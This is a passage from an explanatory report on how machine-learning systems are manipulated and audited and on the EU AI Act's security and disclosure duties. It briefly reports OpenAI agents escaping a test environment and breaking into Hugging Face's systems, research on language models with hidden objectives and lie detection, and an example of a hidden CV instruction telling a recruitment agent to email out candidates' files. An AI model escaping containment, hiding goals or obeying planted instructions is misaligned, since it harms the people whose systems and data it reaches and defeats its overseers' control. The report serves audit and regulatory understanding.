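Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, tested this on data about 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida (COMPAS), 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. They made the biased model, f, as biased as possible by having it decide by race alone in the US data and by sex alone in the German data. The harmless model used one or two irrelevant features in the US data and the loan rate as a share of income in the German data. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, separated real inputs from altered ones.

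The table shows the results on the held-out tenth of the data when ψ uses a single feature. An explanation counts as fooled if it ranked that feature first instead of race or sex. The last column shows how often the model built to fool SHAP still made the same decision as f.

| Dataset | LIME fooled (%) | SHAP fooled (%) | Same decision as f (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100 | 84 | 91 |
| Communities and crime | 100 | 100 | 75 |
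| German credit | 91 | 85 | 80 |

The models built to fool LIME made the same decisions as f every time. To fool SHAP, however, the German model had to decide differently from f for a fifth of real applicants. When ψ used two features, the success rate against SHAP fell to 67 per cent on COMPAS and 71 per cent on the communities data. The German figures are rough because they come from only 100 applicants.

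The attack fails if the lender can't reliably recognise altered inputs, and a model built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeats the attack and reports that a metric called AXE always scored the correct explanation above the manipulated ones. A simpler check, which needs no explanations, is to look at a list of the lender's real decisions. If the lender decides by sex alone, the list will immediately show that it approves every applicant of one sex and none of the other, though subtler bias takes more data to find.

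### Fairwashing

Fairwashing means making an unfair system look fair. *Fairwashing* (2019) describes a version in which a company keeps its model unchanged and looks for a simple, readable model that imitates it but treats groups more equally. The company then presents the simple model as the explanation of the whole system or of particular decisions.

*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) shows that such a stand-in can also justify later decisions about other people and can transfer to other models. An auditor can check whether the stand-in imitates the real model equally well for every group. A poor match for one group is suspicious, but any simplified model is imperfect, so some mismatch is expected even without manipulation.

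Even an accurate explanation can mislead. Suppose the lender's model takes 1.4 points off anyone from one district. An applicant there whose other details score 0 gets a total of −1.4 and is refused a loan. The lender could truthfully reply that the applicant would have got the loan with an income 0.7 standard deviations higher, and never mention the district. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) points out that a decision can have several valid counterfactuals, and that a company can choose one that avoids a sensitive attribute.

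### Answering the auditor differently

A regulator can submit test applications to a lender instead of relying on explanations, but a lender that recognises these applications can treat them differently from the public's. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, a public tool for searching advertisements. Reuters found that Meta had monitored the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, run the same searches itself and deleted the results.

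A lender may need only a few false answers. Suppose the regulator lets approval rates for men and women differ by up to 5 percentage points, and the lender's real gap is 10. If the smaller group in the audit has n_min applications, the lender has to change at least

m = (0.10 − 0.05) × n_min

answers. In an audit of 200 men and 200 women, that is ten out of 400. If only 40 of the 400 are women, two are enough.

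The regulator can include k applications for which it already knows what the lender tells the public. If the lender can't tell which they are, the chance of catching at least one false answer is

1 − (1 − m/n)^k

where n is the size of the audit. With ten false answers out of 400, five such applications give a 12 per cent chance and fifty give 72 per cent.

Godinot and colleagues propose hiding from the lender which applications the regulator checks. The lender commits to its answers for, say, 2,000 applications. A cryptographic method called private information retrieval then lets the regulator read 400 of the answers without the lender learning which ones. The lender has to make all 2,000 look fair, with a safety margin in case the regulator picks an unfavourable 400. In calculations for three datasets, this often roughly doubled the chance of catching a cheating lender. However, the calculations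 assume enough false answers for the lender to pass, and a careful lender might need fewer, so the real improvement could be smaller.

All of this depends on knowing something about how the lender treats real people. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) prove that a regulator who sees only an interface run by the company can't detect false answers that are consistent and look fair, however many queries it sends. They recommend a second source, such as what ordinary users see. In a simulation with census data, 127 cross-checks among 750 queries detected manipulation 70 per cent of the time, even though the two sources matched imperfectly. The regulator has to work out for itself how often an honest company's answers would differ between the sources, because otherwise the company could pass off its false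 answers as normal mismatches.

The regulator can also compare the lender's answers with its own records of how past loans turned out. If the answers are much less accurate than those of a working credit model, the lender has probably altered them. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) proves that the regulator must keep these records private, because a lender that knew them could choose answers that look both fair and accurate. These methods also assume an honest auditor. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) examines what happens when the auditor secretly works with the company.

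A company can also pass an audit honestly and change its model afterwards. Suppose a lender has 500 male and 500 female applicants and approves 60 per cent of the men and 50 per cent of the women. An auditor records 400 of these decisions, chosen as well as possible, and the lender has to keep them. According to a formula in *Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026), the lender can still double the gap from 10 to 20 percentage points by changing other decisions. This assumes a model flexible enough to change any decision separately. In experiments, ordinary models left less room for manipulation, and larger audits reduced it further but did not eliminate it.

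### What each kind of access can establish

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measured how much access to a model's internals helps an auditor. The study trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a developer who sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different, similar input. It scored each detector by how often it ranked a false answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing scores 0.5. Detectors that saw only the model's decisions stayed at 0.5 regardless of the number of queries. Adding the model's raw score and internal activations raised the average to about 0.7. Internal access hardly improved estimates of a gap between two groups, but more queries improved them considerably.

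Results from one kind of manipulation may not carry over to another. Goyal and colleagues trained detectors to find lies in language models' answers by examining the models' internals. The detectors scored 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training but only 0.67 on other kinds. Goyal and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a team with access to a language model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

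How much an on-site inspection can reveal depends on its terms. In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, they were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

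The table applies four kinds of access to the lender.

| Access | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Error rates and approval gaps in the answers the auditor receives | Whether the public gets the same answers, and whether a rare trigger exists |
| Model weights | How this copy of the model decides on any given input | Whether the lender uses this copy, and whether it contains a well-hidden backdoor |
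| Training records | Where the data came from, and whether repeating the training gives the same model | Whether the data was true, and whether someone rigged the random numbers |
| On-site inspection | Which model, thresholds and manual overrides the lender uses that day | What the lender changes later or keeps out of sight |

An auditor can close some of these gaps by combining methods of inspection. For example, it can compute a cryptographic hash of the weights it examined and compare it with the hash of the model on the lender's servers. Repeating this check unannounced would show whether the lender had since switched models. At the European bank, the archived scorings exposed the loan officers. Querying the rating system or examining its weights would not have exposed them, because the system worked as designed.

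### What openness does contribute

Many faults are accidents that nobody has tried to hide, and inspection is good at finding them. *Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications* (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2022) shows how the developers of a network attack detector can use explanations to find and remove features that the model relies on by mistake. It also shows cases where explanations could mislead developers. In the research it reviews, explanations were most often meant for a model's users, but only 14 per cent of the cases included a user study, so it is often unclear how much the explanations help. Applicants who are given reasons for a decision can also find mistakes, such as a wrong debt in the credit register.

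Good records also let an investigator reproduce a failure. If the lender keeps each application with the model version and threshold it used, the investigator can rerun the decision and see whether the fault was in the data, the model or a later step. If the lender has not kept the old version, it and a refused applicant may end up disputing a decision that can no longer be rerun.

Access to a model helps outsiders report weaknesses before criminals use them. The Skylight Cyber researchers could study Cylance's antivirus model because it was on their own computer. A criminal could have done the same, but the researchers' report led BlackBerry to change the product.

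Disclosure also makes it easier to establish who was responsible. If Snoogle has to sign a statement of the data, code and random numbers it used, and the bank later discovers a backdoor, investigators can compare the statement with what Snoogle did. A lender that gives a regulator false answers also risks being caught, because an old log or a former employee may contradict those answers years later.

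## What the EU AI Act requires for security

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It does not require proof that a model is free of tampering, which no inspection can provide. A system is high-risk if it belongs to a use or product category to which the Act applies its fullest set of requirements. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives credit scoring for loans and CV-sorting software as examples. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) delays the duties for uses like these until 2 December 2027.

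Article 15 binds the provider, meaning whoever develops a system or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under their own name. If a bank hires Snoogle to build a loan model and runs it under the bank's name, the bank is the provider and is responsible for Snoogle's work. If the bank instead buys a finished scoring product, it is a deployer and mainly has to follow the vendor's instructions.

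### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Article 15(1) of the Act (European Commission, *Article 15*) requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) compares the article with machine-learning research and points out that the Act defines neither "consistently" nor "lifecycle". A lender could measure consistency by how much its model's accuracy varies from month to month, but some variation is unavoidable and the Act sets no limit on it.

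Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy, robustness and other aspects of performance. It does not mention cybersecurity by name, but defences against attack need agreed measurements at least as much, because published defences have a poor record under independent testing.

Paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use. The choice of metric also affects how secure a model looks, because researchers often measure resistance to attack as the accuracy a model loses. In the credit experiment by Niewzwaag and colleagues, the share of defaulters that a logistic regression caught fell by 10.8 percentage points under a one-step attack, but overall accuracy fell by about 2 points because most borrowers repaid. A provider that reported overall accuracy would make the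 loss look about a fifth as large. The Act leaves the choice of metric to the provider, and Nolte and colleagues suggest that researchers look into "robustness hacking", or choosing the metric that makes the model look best.

Paragraph 4 covers robustness, which in the Act means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies. A provider can achieve it partly through backup plans, such as manual review when the credit register is offline. If a system keeps learning while in use, the provider also has to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs affect later inputs. For example, a lender whose model refuses all applicants from a town gets no repayment records from that town. Nolte and colleagues argue that providers may also have to deal with feedback loops in systems that don't keep learning, because the loops reduce the accuracy that paragraph 1 requires.

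Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, first requires systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. Model hijacking alters a system's use, a lie that gets one loan approved alters an output, and poisoning that makes the whole model fail alters its performance. The provider's technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control five kinds of problem.

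| Term in paragraph 5 | Technical meaning | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Tampering with training data, as the broker did with the beekeeping loans | Some newer models also read labelled example rows each time they make a prediction |
| Model poisoning | Tampering with pre-trained components used in training | An intruder who changes the finished model's weights has not touched such a component |
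| Adversarial examples or model evasion | Inputs designed to make the model err | When an applicant invents an income, the model scores the false figure correctly |
| Confidentiality attacks | Model extraction, membership inference and model inversion | Copying a model does not alter its use, outputs or performance |
| Model flaws | No settled meaning | A flaw is not an attack |

The Act's list of attacks does not include prompt injection or attacks that make a system unavailable. Nolte and colleagues read the list as non-exhaustive, so the Act's general security duty can still cover them.

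"Model flaws" is the least clear of the five terms. In ordinary software, a flaw is usually a programmer's mistake, but the listed attacks work against models that have no coding errors. Nolte and colleagues suggest reading the term as flaws that let someone exploit a vulnerability specific to AI. This reading fits the paragraph's purpose but adds little to the list, because any successful attack would reveal such a flaw.

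### From "technical robustness" to cybersecurity

Because the Act puts deliberate attacks under cybersecurity, a research paper on "adversarial robustness" may contain evidence for paragraph 5 rather than paragraph 4.

Nolte and colleagues trace this split through the documents that led to the Act. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the Commission published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, which included resilience to attack in "technical robustness and safety" and, according to Nolte and colleagues, did not mention cybersecurity. The Commission's 2020 White Paper still put attacks under "robustness and accuracy". Its 2021 draft of the Act was the first official document to separate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and it moved attacks to cybersecurity. Recital 27, in the final Act's non-binding preamble, summarises the 2019 guidelines and still counts resistance to tampering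 as technical robustness.

Paragraphs 4 and 5 therefore divide threats by intent, which a provider often can't observe. The European bank's rating system received the same data whether a loan officer was correcting a typing mistake or trying to get a bad loan approved. A lender has to prepare for both cases, and a log of every scoring helps with each.

### How resilient a system has to be

Paragraph 4 requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to faults, while paragraph 5 requires it only to be "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the robustness standard in paragraph 4 is somewhat stricter. They suggest that providers have more control over faults than over attackers, who keep changing their methods. This explanation is only partly convincing, because a lender can't fully control whether a clerk misreads a payslip but can check debts against a credit register,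 which stops many deliberate lies.

The difference in wording could matter when robustness and cybersecurity conflict. When Niewzwaag and colleagues trained their logistic regression on one attack, it resisted that attack much better but coped somewhat worse with random corruption of the inputs. The training improved cybersecurity but reduced robustness, which the Act words more strictly. A provider could probably still justify this trade-off, because the Act lets providers balance requirements against each other, takes account of the state of the art and accepts some remaining risk, but the provider should record its reasons.

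Article 15 applies to whole systems, whereas most research tests models. Nolte and colleagues argue that a provider must assess each component separately and then combine the results. This is necessary but can miss attacks that exploit how the components work together. At the European bank, the formula and the threshold both worked, but officers could keep changing the inputs until a loan passed, so a provider should also test the whole process, including the people in it.

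Paragraph 4 of Article 15 requires both technical and organisational measures, but paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions. The EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) and its NIS 2 directive on network security require both kinds for security. Nolte and colleagues find it unclear whether Article 15 implies organisational measures against attacks as well, but they note that deployers, at least, must take such measures to use a system as instructed. The omission in paragraph 5 is serious for a lender, because some of its best protections are organisational, such as having a second person sign off on changed inputs and setting bonuses that don't reward bad loans. A vendor could supply a technically sound scoring system to a bank whose bonuses encourage officers to manipulate it.

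### Is a loan applicant an "unauthorised third party"?

The cybersecurity duty does not yet apply to loan systems, so no court has ruled on whether a loan applicant counts as an "unauthorised third party". An applicant is a third party in the ordinary sense, because they are neither the provider nor the deployer. It is less clear that they are "unauthorised", because the lender invites people to apply.

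The invitation is better read as covering truthful applications but not forged payslips. Otherwise the duty to deal with adversarial examples would mean little for any system open to the public, since most attackers of such a system use a form or upload page that they are allowed to use.

An applicant who moves a credit-card balance into a partner's name is a harder case, because every figure on the form is true. Paragraph 5 probably doesn't cover this kind of gaming. The applicant did design the input to make the model err, which is a reason to treat this as an attack. But recital 76 describes the attackers as "malicious third parties", and it would be a stretch to call someone malicious for accurately reporting their debts.

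The rest of Article 15 may still cover gaming. Gaming makes the model less accurate, and paragraph 4 mentions faults that arise from a system's interaction with people. Nolte and colleagues count it as a robustness problem when a model's outputs change the population it is applied to. A lender whose model gets worse as applicants learn the rules may therefore have to act under paragraphs 1 and 4, even if nobody has attacked the model.

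Paragraph 5 refers to unauthorised third parties, a description that fits insiders badly. The loan officers at the European bank were its employees, and the bank had authorised them to enter data. A court might treat an officer who enters false figures as unauthorised, but it would have more trouble calling the officer a third party when the bank is the provider. Snoogle is a third party if it builds a model for a bank that acts as provider. If Snoogle sells the finished system under its own name, it is the provider, and the paragraph does not describe a provider that attacks its own customers. The bank would then have to rely on its contract and on the law against fraud.

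### Attacked systems that Article 15 leaves out

Annex III of the Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. A model that decides on loans must therefore meet Article 15, but one that detects stolen cards need not, even though criminals have a strong incentive to attack it. Nolte and colleagues note that the Act addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, not how often criminals attack a system. A wrong fraud alert can still harm someone, for example by blocking their only bank account.

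Malware detectors, spam filters, car insurance fraud detectors and AI reviewers of research papers are not on the list either. Annex III covers safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply, but a recital excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. An antivirus product like Cylance's would therefore not be covered even if it protected a power station. Annex III also excludes biometric checks whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be, the kind that the Shanghai group beat with animated portraits.

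Other EU laws still apply to many of these systems. For example, the Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for antivirus software, and separate financial rules require banks to protect their computer systems.

A fraud detector that the Act would exempt on its own may still need testing when it is part of a credit system. Suppose a lender runs every payslip through a fraud detector before its credit model scores the application. The credit system's security then depends partly on the detector. If providers must assess each component, as Nolte and colleagues argue, the lender may have to test the detector as well.

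### A draft standard for AI cybersecurity

Article 15 is too general for an engineer to build or test against. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the details. Once the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers.

The standard for paragraph 5 is still a draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), usually called prEN 18282. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write the standards for the Act. The draft sets out a sequence of steps, which the table applies to the broker who plants a backdoor with beekeeping loans.

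| Step in the draft | What the lender might record |
|---|---|
| Circumstances | Brokers submit applications, and the lender retrains its model every year |
| Vulnerabilities | A rare loan purpose can acquire a large weight |
| Threats | A broker files many good loans with that purpose, then uses it for bad ones |
| Risks | How likely this is, and how much the lender could lose |
| Measures | Prevent: cap the records from any one broker. Detect: change only the purpose on refused applications and count the new approvals. Respond: stop using the model. Resolve: remove the broker's records and retrain. Control: have a person review loans with rare purposes |
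| Tests | Plant similar records in a copy of the training data and see whether the checks find them |
| Documentation | The reasoning and results for every step |

The draft covers the same five kinds of measure for each of the five problems listed in paragraph 5. In some respects it is broader than the Act. Its definition of data poisoning includes data that a model reads or retrieves during use, which would cover the example rows used by newer tabular models. It also defines direct and indirect prompt injection. Its scope includes organisational solutions, but its annex of recommended organisational controls is only informative, so a provider could follow the standard without adopting them.

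It is narrower in other respects. It defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", but Skylight Cyber fooled Cylance's detector by adding about five megabytes of text from a video game. It separately defines model evasion broadly enough to cover that attack, so the narrow definition may do little harm.

The draft also covers only AI-specific vulnerabilities. Nolte and colleagues propose identifying these by replacing the AI model with handwritten rules and seeing whether the vulnerability disappears. The beekeeping backdoor would disappear, because handwritten rules don't learn from planted loans, but forged payslips would still work, because a handwritten scorecard would also accept a false income. By this test, a lender could follow prEN 18282 and still do nothing about forged payslips, which are probably the most common attack on its system. The lender could then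 still be in breach of the general duty in paragraph 5, which covers all system vulnerabilities.

Two clauses of the draft are especially important to how useful its tests are. One covers what testers assume the attacker knows. A weak defence can pass if testers assume the attacker has never heard of it, so a lender should have them assume the attacker has a copy of the model and knows which figures the lender checks.

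The other clause sets acceptance criteria, which define when a test result is good enough. The draft is meant to provide "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure works, but the clause is less than a page long, which leaves little room for pass marks suited to systems as different as loan models and medical devices. Under the introduction, a provider may also replace techniques that are not reasonably attainable if it justifies the alternative in its documentation. Much will probably depend on the provider's judgement of which risks are acceptable.

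The draft standard went out for public enquiry on 7 May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. DIN (2026), Germany's national standards body, announced that people there could comment until 15 July. No result seems to be public. In September 2026 Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, still listed the standard as under development, and iTeh Standards had given 12 January 2027 as the publication date.

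The comments may not change the first edition. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that, as an exceptional and temporary measure, the two bodies can skip the usual final vote after a positive enquiry and leave comments for the next version. Providers get the standard sooner, but a weakness pointed out in July could still be in the published text. On 27 November 2026, Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, called for more openness in how these standards are made (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

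The first standard approved under the Act covers quality management, as CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports. It takes legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard can help a lender organise its security work, but prEN 18282 is meant to become the detailed standard for resisting attacks.

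### Certificates and the Cyber Resilience Act

A provider can also rely on a certificate under the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019. Article 42(2) of the AI Act treats a certified system as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, but only as far as the certificate covers them. For example, a certificate for the bank's servers would not cover the poisoning of loan records.

The two laws also define cybersecurity differently. Nolte and colleagues point out that the 2019 law's definition covers accidents as well as attacks, while the AI Act puts accidents under robustness. A certifier might therefore test how a system handles accidental failures, but under Article 42(2) the certification would not count towards the robustness requirement. Nolte and colleagues expect this overlap to cause confusion.

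Makers of high-risk AI products can also meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements through the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for software and connected devices sold in the EU. Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a product counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if the product and the maker's processes meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements, and the maker's declaration of conformity shows the level of protection that Article 15 of the AI Act requires. The maker still has to show accuracy and robustness separately. According to a recital of the AI Act, the maker's risk assessment should consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks, so an ordinary software security checklist is not enough.

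A vendor that sells loan-scoring software could use this route. A bank that builds a model only for its own use generally could not, because it doesn't put a product on the market. The supporting standards are also at an early stage. The first appeared on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

### Language models from another company

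An employer's CV-screening software often runs on a language model from another company. The AI Act has separate rules for these general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. They require an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" only for models with systemic risk (Article 55), meaning models whose capabilities could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but models trained with fewer can also qualify.

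Recital 115 lists the threats, including leaks, theft of the model and ways around its safety measures. The provider must also test the model by attacking it. Nolte and colleagues found no equivalent requirement to make models robust against accidental faults, even for the largest models, although research suggests that these models have such faults too.

The difference between "adequate" and the "appropriate" level in Article 15 is probably accidental. In English, "adequate" could suggest a lower standard, but Nolte and colleagues note that the German, French, Spanish and Italian versions each use a single word for both.

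If an employer's screening software is high-risk, its provider must still meet Article 15, whatever the maker of the language model has done. This makes sense for hidden instructions in CVs, because the software provider's choices strongly affect the risk. The provider decides whether the model sees hidden text at all and how much reasoning the model does. In the experiment by Mu and colleagues, hidden instructions succeeded far more often when GPT-5 Mini did little reasoning.

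Makers of general-purpose models can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with Article 55. The code's security commitments cover insiders as well as outside attackers. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how the code divides responsibility within a company. Each company must assign four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The people in these roles must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code therefore explicitly covers insiders and organisational measures, while Article 15(5) is unclear about both.

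### Why the list suits agents poorly

The attacks listed in Article 15 mostly apply to a model that receives an input and returns an answer. An AI agent also browses websites, keeps notes and uses tools. Suppose a recruitment agent reads a CV with a hidden instruction to email the other candidates' files to an outside address. The term "adversarial example" describes only part of this problem, because the damage also depends on the agent's access to those files and to email. Similarly, an attacker who alters the agent's stored notes does not tamper with its training data or a pre-trained component.

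Limiting what the agent may do is often the best protection in these cases, as with the CV reader that can fill in only a few fixed fields, but nothing in the list suggests this. An agent can also cause harm without any attacker, as when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Paragraph 5 would not cover this, because no third party altered the agent.

The general duty in paragraph 5 is still wide enough to cover attacks on agents, so the main problem is a lack of detail. The draft standard adds some detail, but it covers threats to generative models in a single clause of about a page and the five listed problems in several pages. Article 15 also applies only to high-risk uses, so it would cover an agent that rejects job applicants but usually not one that books flights.

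### Evidence for the loan system

For credit scoring, the Act lets the provider assess its own compliance, without an outside body examining the system before use. The provider's records are therefore the main evidence a supervisor can check later. The table lists evidence that would be reasonable for the loan system, though the Act does not prescribe these particular tests.

| Requirement | Evidence |
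|---|---|
| Accuracy | The shares of defaulters approved and of good borrowers refused, overall and for each relevant group, with reasons for choosing these measures |
| Robustness | Results with typing errors, missing fields and outdated records, and a tested plan for working without the credit register |
| Data poisoning | The source of every training record, the limit per broker, and a comparison of each new model with the previous one |
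| Model poisoning | A signed statement of the data, code and random numbers a supplier used, and a hash of the approved model to compare with the one in use |
| Evasion | The cheapest false application that still gets a loan, found by testers who know the formula and the checks |
| Confidentiality | The fidelity of the best copy testers can build within the lender's query limits, and how well they can identify past borrowers |
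| The whole chain | An exercise in which testers play the applicant, the broker and the loan officer, and a log of every scoring |

For evasion, the provider can report how much each check increases the smallest lie that works. For the refused applicant, confirming debts raised this minimum from 0.467 to 0.7 standard deviations. The provider should convert these figures into euros and estimate how many applicants could get away with a lie of that size. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends partly on the size of the loans, since a check that is sufficient for a €500 loan may be too weak for a mortgage.

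Testing can't rule out some risks, such as a well-hidden backdoor in a model that Snoogle built. The bank can reduce this risk by supplying the random numbers and repeating the training itself. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of security rather than a guarantee, so the bank can accept the remaining risk. It should still record that risk and limit the damage, for example by having a person review the largest loans.

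The evidence also goes out of date. The draft standard includes a clause on events in a system's life that call for new tests. For a lender, these would include retraining the model, changing the application form, taking on a new data supplier and discovering a new kind of fraud. After such an event, the lender should repeat every test whose result could be affected.

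## What EU law requires to be disclosed, and to whom

A lender could show its security evidence only to a supervisor. Other EU rules set out who must be told about the system. A bank that buys the system gets instructions, people who talk to a chatbot are told that it is one, refused applicants get reasons, authorities get documents and logs, and the public gets a register. Most of these duties come from the AI Act, and some from the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR). Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lists vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency as separate risks.

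### What a vendor must tell the bank

If a bank buys its loan-scoring system from a vendor, the current text of the European Commission's *Article 13* requires the vendor to design the system so that the bank can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The vendor must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose and limits, how people should oversee it, how to keep its logs and, where applicable, how to explain its results.

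The instructions must also state the level of cybersecurity that the vendor has tested and the bank can expect, along with any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. A transparency duty therefore requires the vendor to disclose facts about security, some of which could help an attacker.

How much they help depends on the wording. A vendor could report that the refused applicant would have got the loan by understating debt by 0.467 standard deviations. A dishonest loan officer could pass this on to clients. The vendor could instead write that the tested level assumes the bank confirms debts with a credit register, that false debts can change decisions without this check, and that no employee should be able to change an input and rescore an application alone. This version is more useful to the bank because it lists the safeguards the bank needs. An attacker learns little from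 it, since most borrowers already expect a lender to check their debts.

Article 13 doesn't specify how to express a level of cybersecurity. A vendor could report the share of test attacks that succeeded with and without the recommended checks. The bank could then compare products without learning how to carry out an attack.

Vendors can disclose only what they know. Punzi and colleagues describe this problem in recruitment software built on another company's language model. If the model's maker withholds technical information, the software provider may lack evidence that its product complies, the employer may struggle to oversee the product, and the applicant may get a poor explanation. The AI Act requires the software provider and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The 2026 regulation made breaches of this duty punishable by fines.

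### Chatbots and AI-generated documents

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission, providers must design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting directly with one, and must put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Organisations that use AI must tell people when they use deepfakes, emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, or when they publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest without human review. The Commission has also adopted guidelines on these duties.

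Article 50 covers a bank's chatbot but not a model that scores loan applications in the background. Article 26, which does not apply yet, requires the bank to tell applicants when a high-risk system helped to decide their case.

An attacker gains almost nothing from a notice that they are talking to a chatbot. They might read it and think of trying prompt injection, but they could have got the same idea from a short conversation.

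The marks on AI-generated content may even help a lender's software detect a payslip faked with an image generator. But a careful forger can remove the mark or use a tool that never adds one, and some honest applicants use AI to tidy up truthful documents. A mark is therefore a good reason to check a payslip against other records, but not to refuse the loan.

Generators on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to start adding marks. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, notes that this extra time did not apply to the other duties in Article 50.

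### Reasons for a refused applicant

A refused applicant may have a right to an explanation under both the GDPR and the AI Act. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The newer right is in Article 86 of the AI Act, the text of which is available on the unofficial website artificialintelligenceact.eu.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
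|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Those made solely by automated means, with legal or similarly significant effects | Those based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III, with similar effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Who must explain | Whoever controls the personal data | The deployer |
| What they must explain | The logic involved, and the significance and expected consequences for the person | The role of the AI system in the procedure, and the main elements of the decision |

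The rights differ most when a person makes the final decision. If a loan officer seriously considers each application and uses the model's score as one factor, the GDPR right may not apply, but Article 86 can. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this difference in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, when it held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

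Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, argues that the article may have limited practical effect because the GDPR already covers similar ground. This is probably right for consumer loans, especially as the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, also provides for an explanation and a human review when a lender assesses creditworthiness automatically. Article 86 should matter more to job applicants, because a recruiter usually makes the final choice.

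*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. A letter with only "insufficient creditworthiness" as the reason doesn't allow this, because the applicant can't tell which figure might be wrong.

### The Court of Justice on a refused phone contract

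The leading case on what an explanation must contain began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract that would have cost about €10 a month. The refusal followed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The information Dun & Bradstreet later gave CK suggested that her credit rating was good, which didn't explain the refusal.

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held in Case C-203/22 that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to CK's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, though the Court did not require any particular technique.

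The ruling therefore doesn't require a lender to disclose its model's weights, which would be most useful to someone copying the model. But the words "actually applied" rule out a false explanation. In the earlier example of a lender that takes 1.4 points off anyone from one district, a letter that mentioned only income would be hard to defend, even if a higher income would have got the applicant the loan.

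Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that the information was a trade secret. The Court held that a company that makes this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law may not exclude trade secrets from the right of access as a general rule.

A lender that fears gaming can use this procedure to argue that a threshold should stay secret. It would probably have to show that the threshold is a trade secret, because the ruling doesn't make the risk of gaming a separate ground for refusal. It also has to convince someone who can see the threshold and judge whether the fear is realistic.

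### Uber and Ola in Amsterdam

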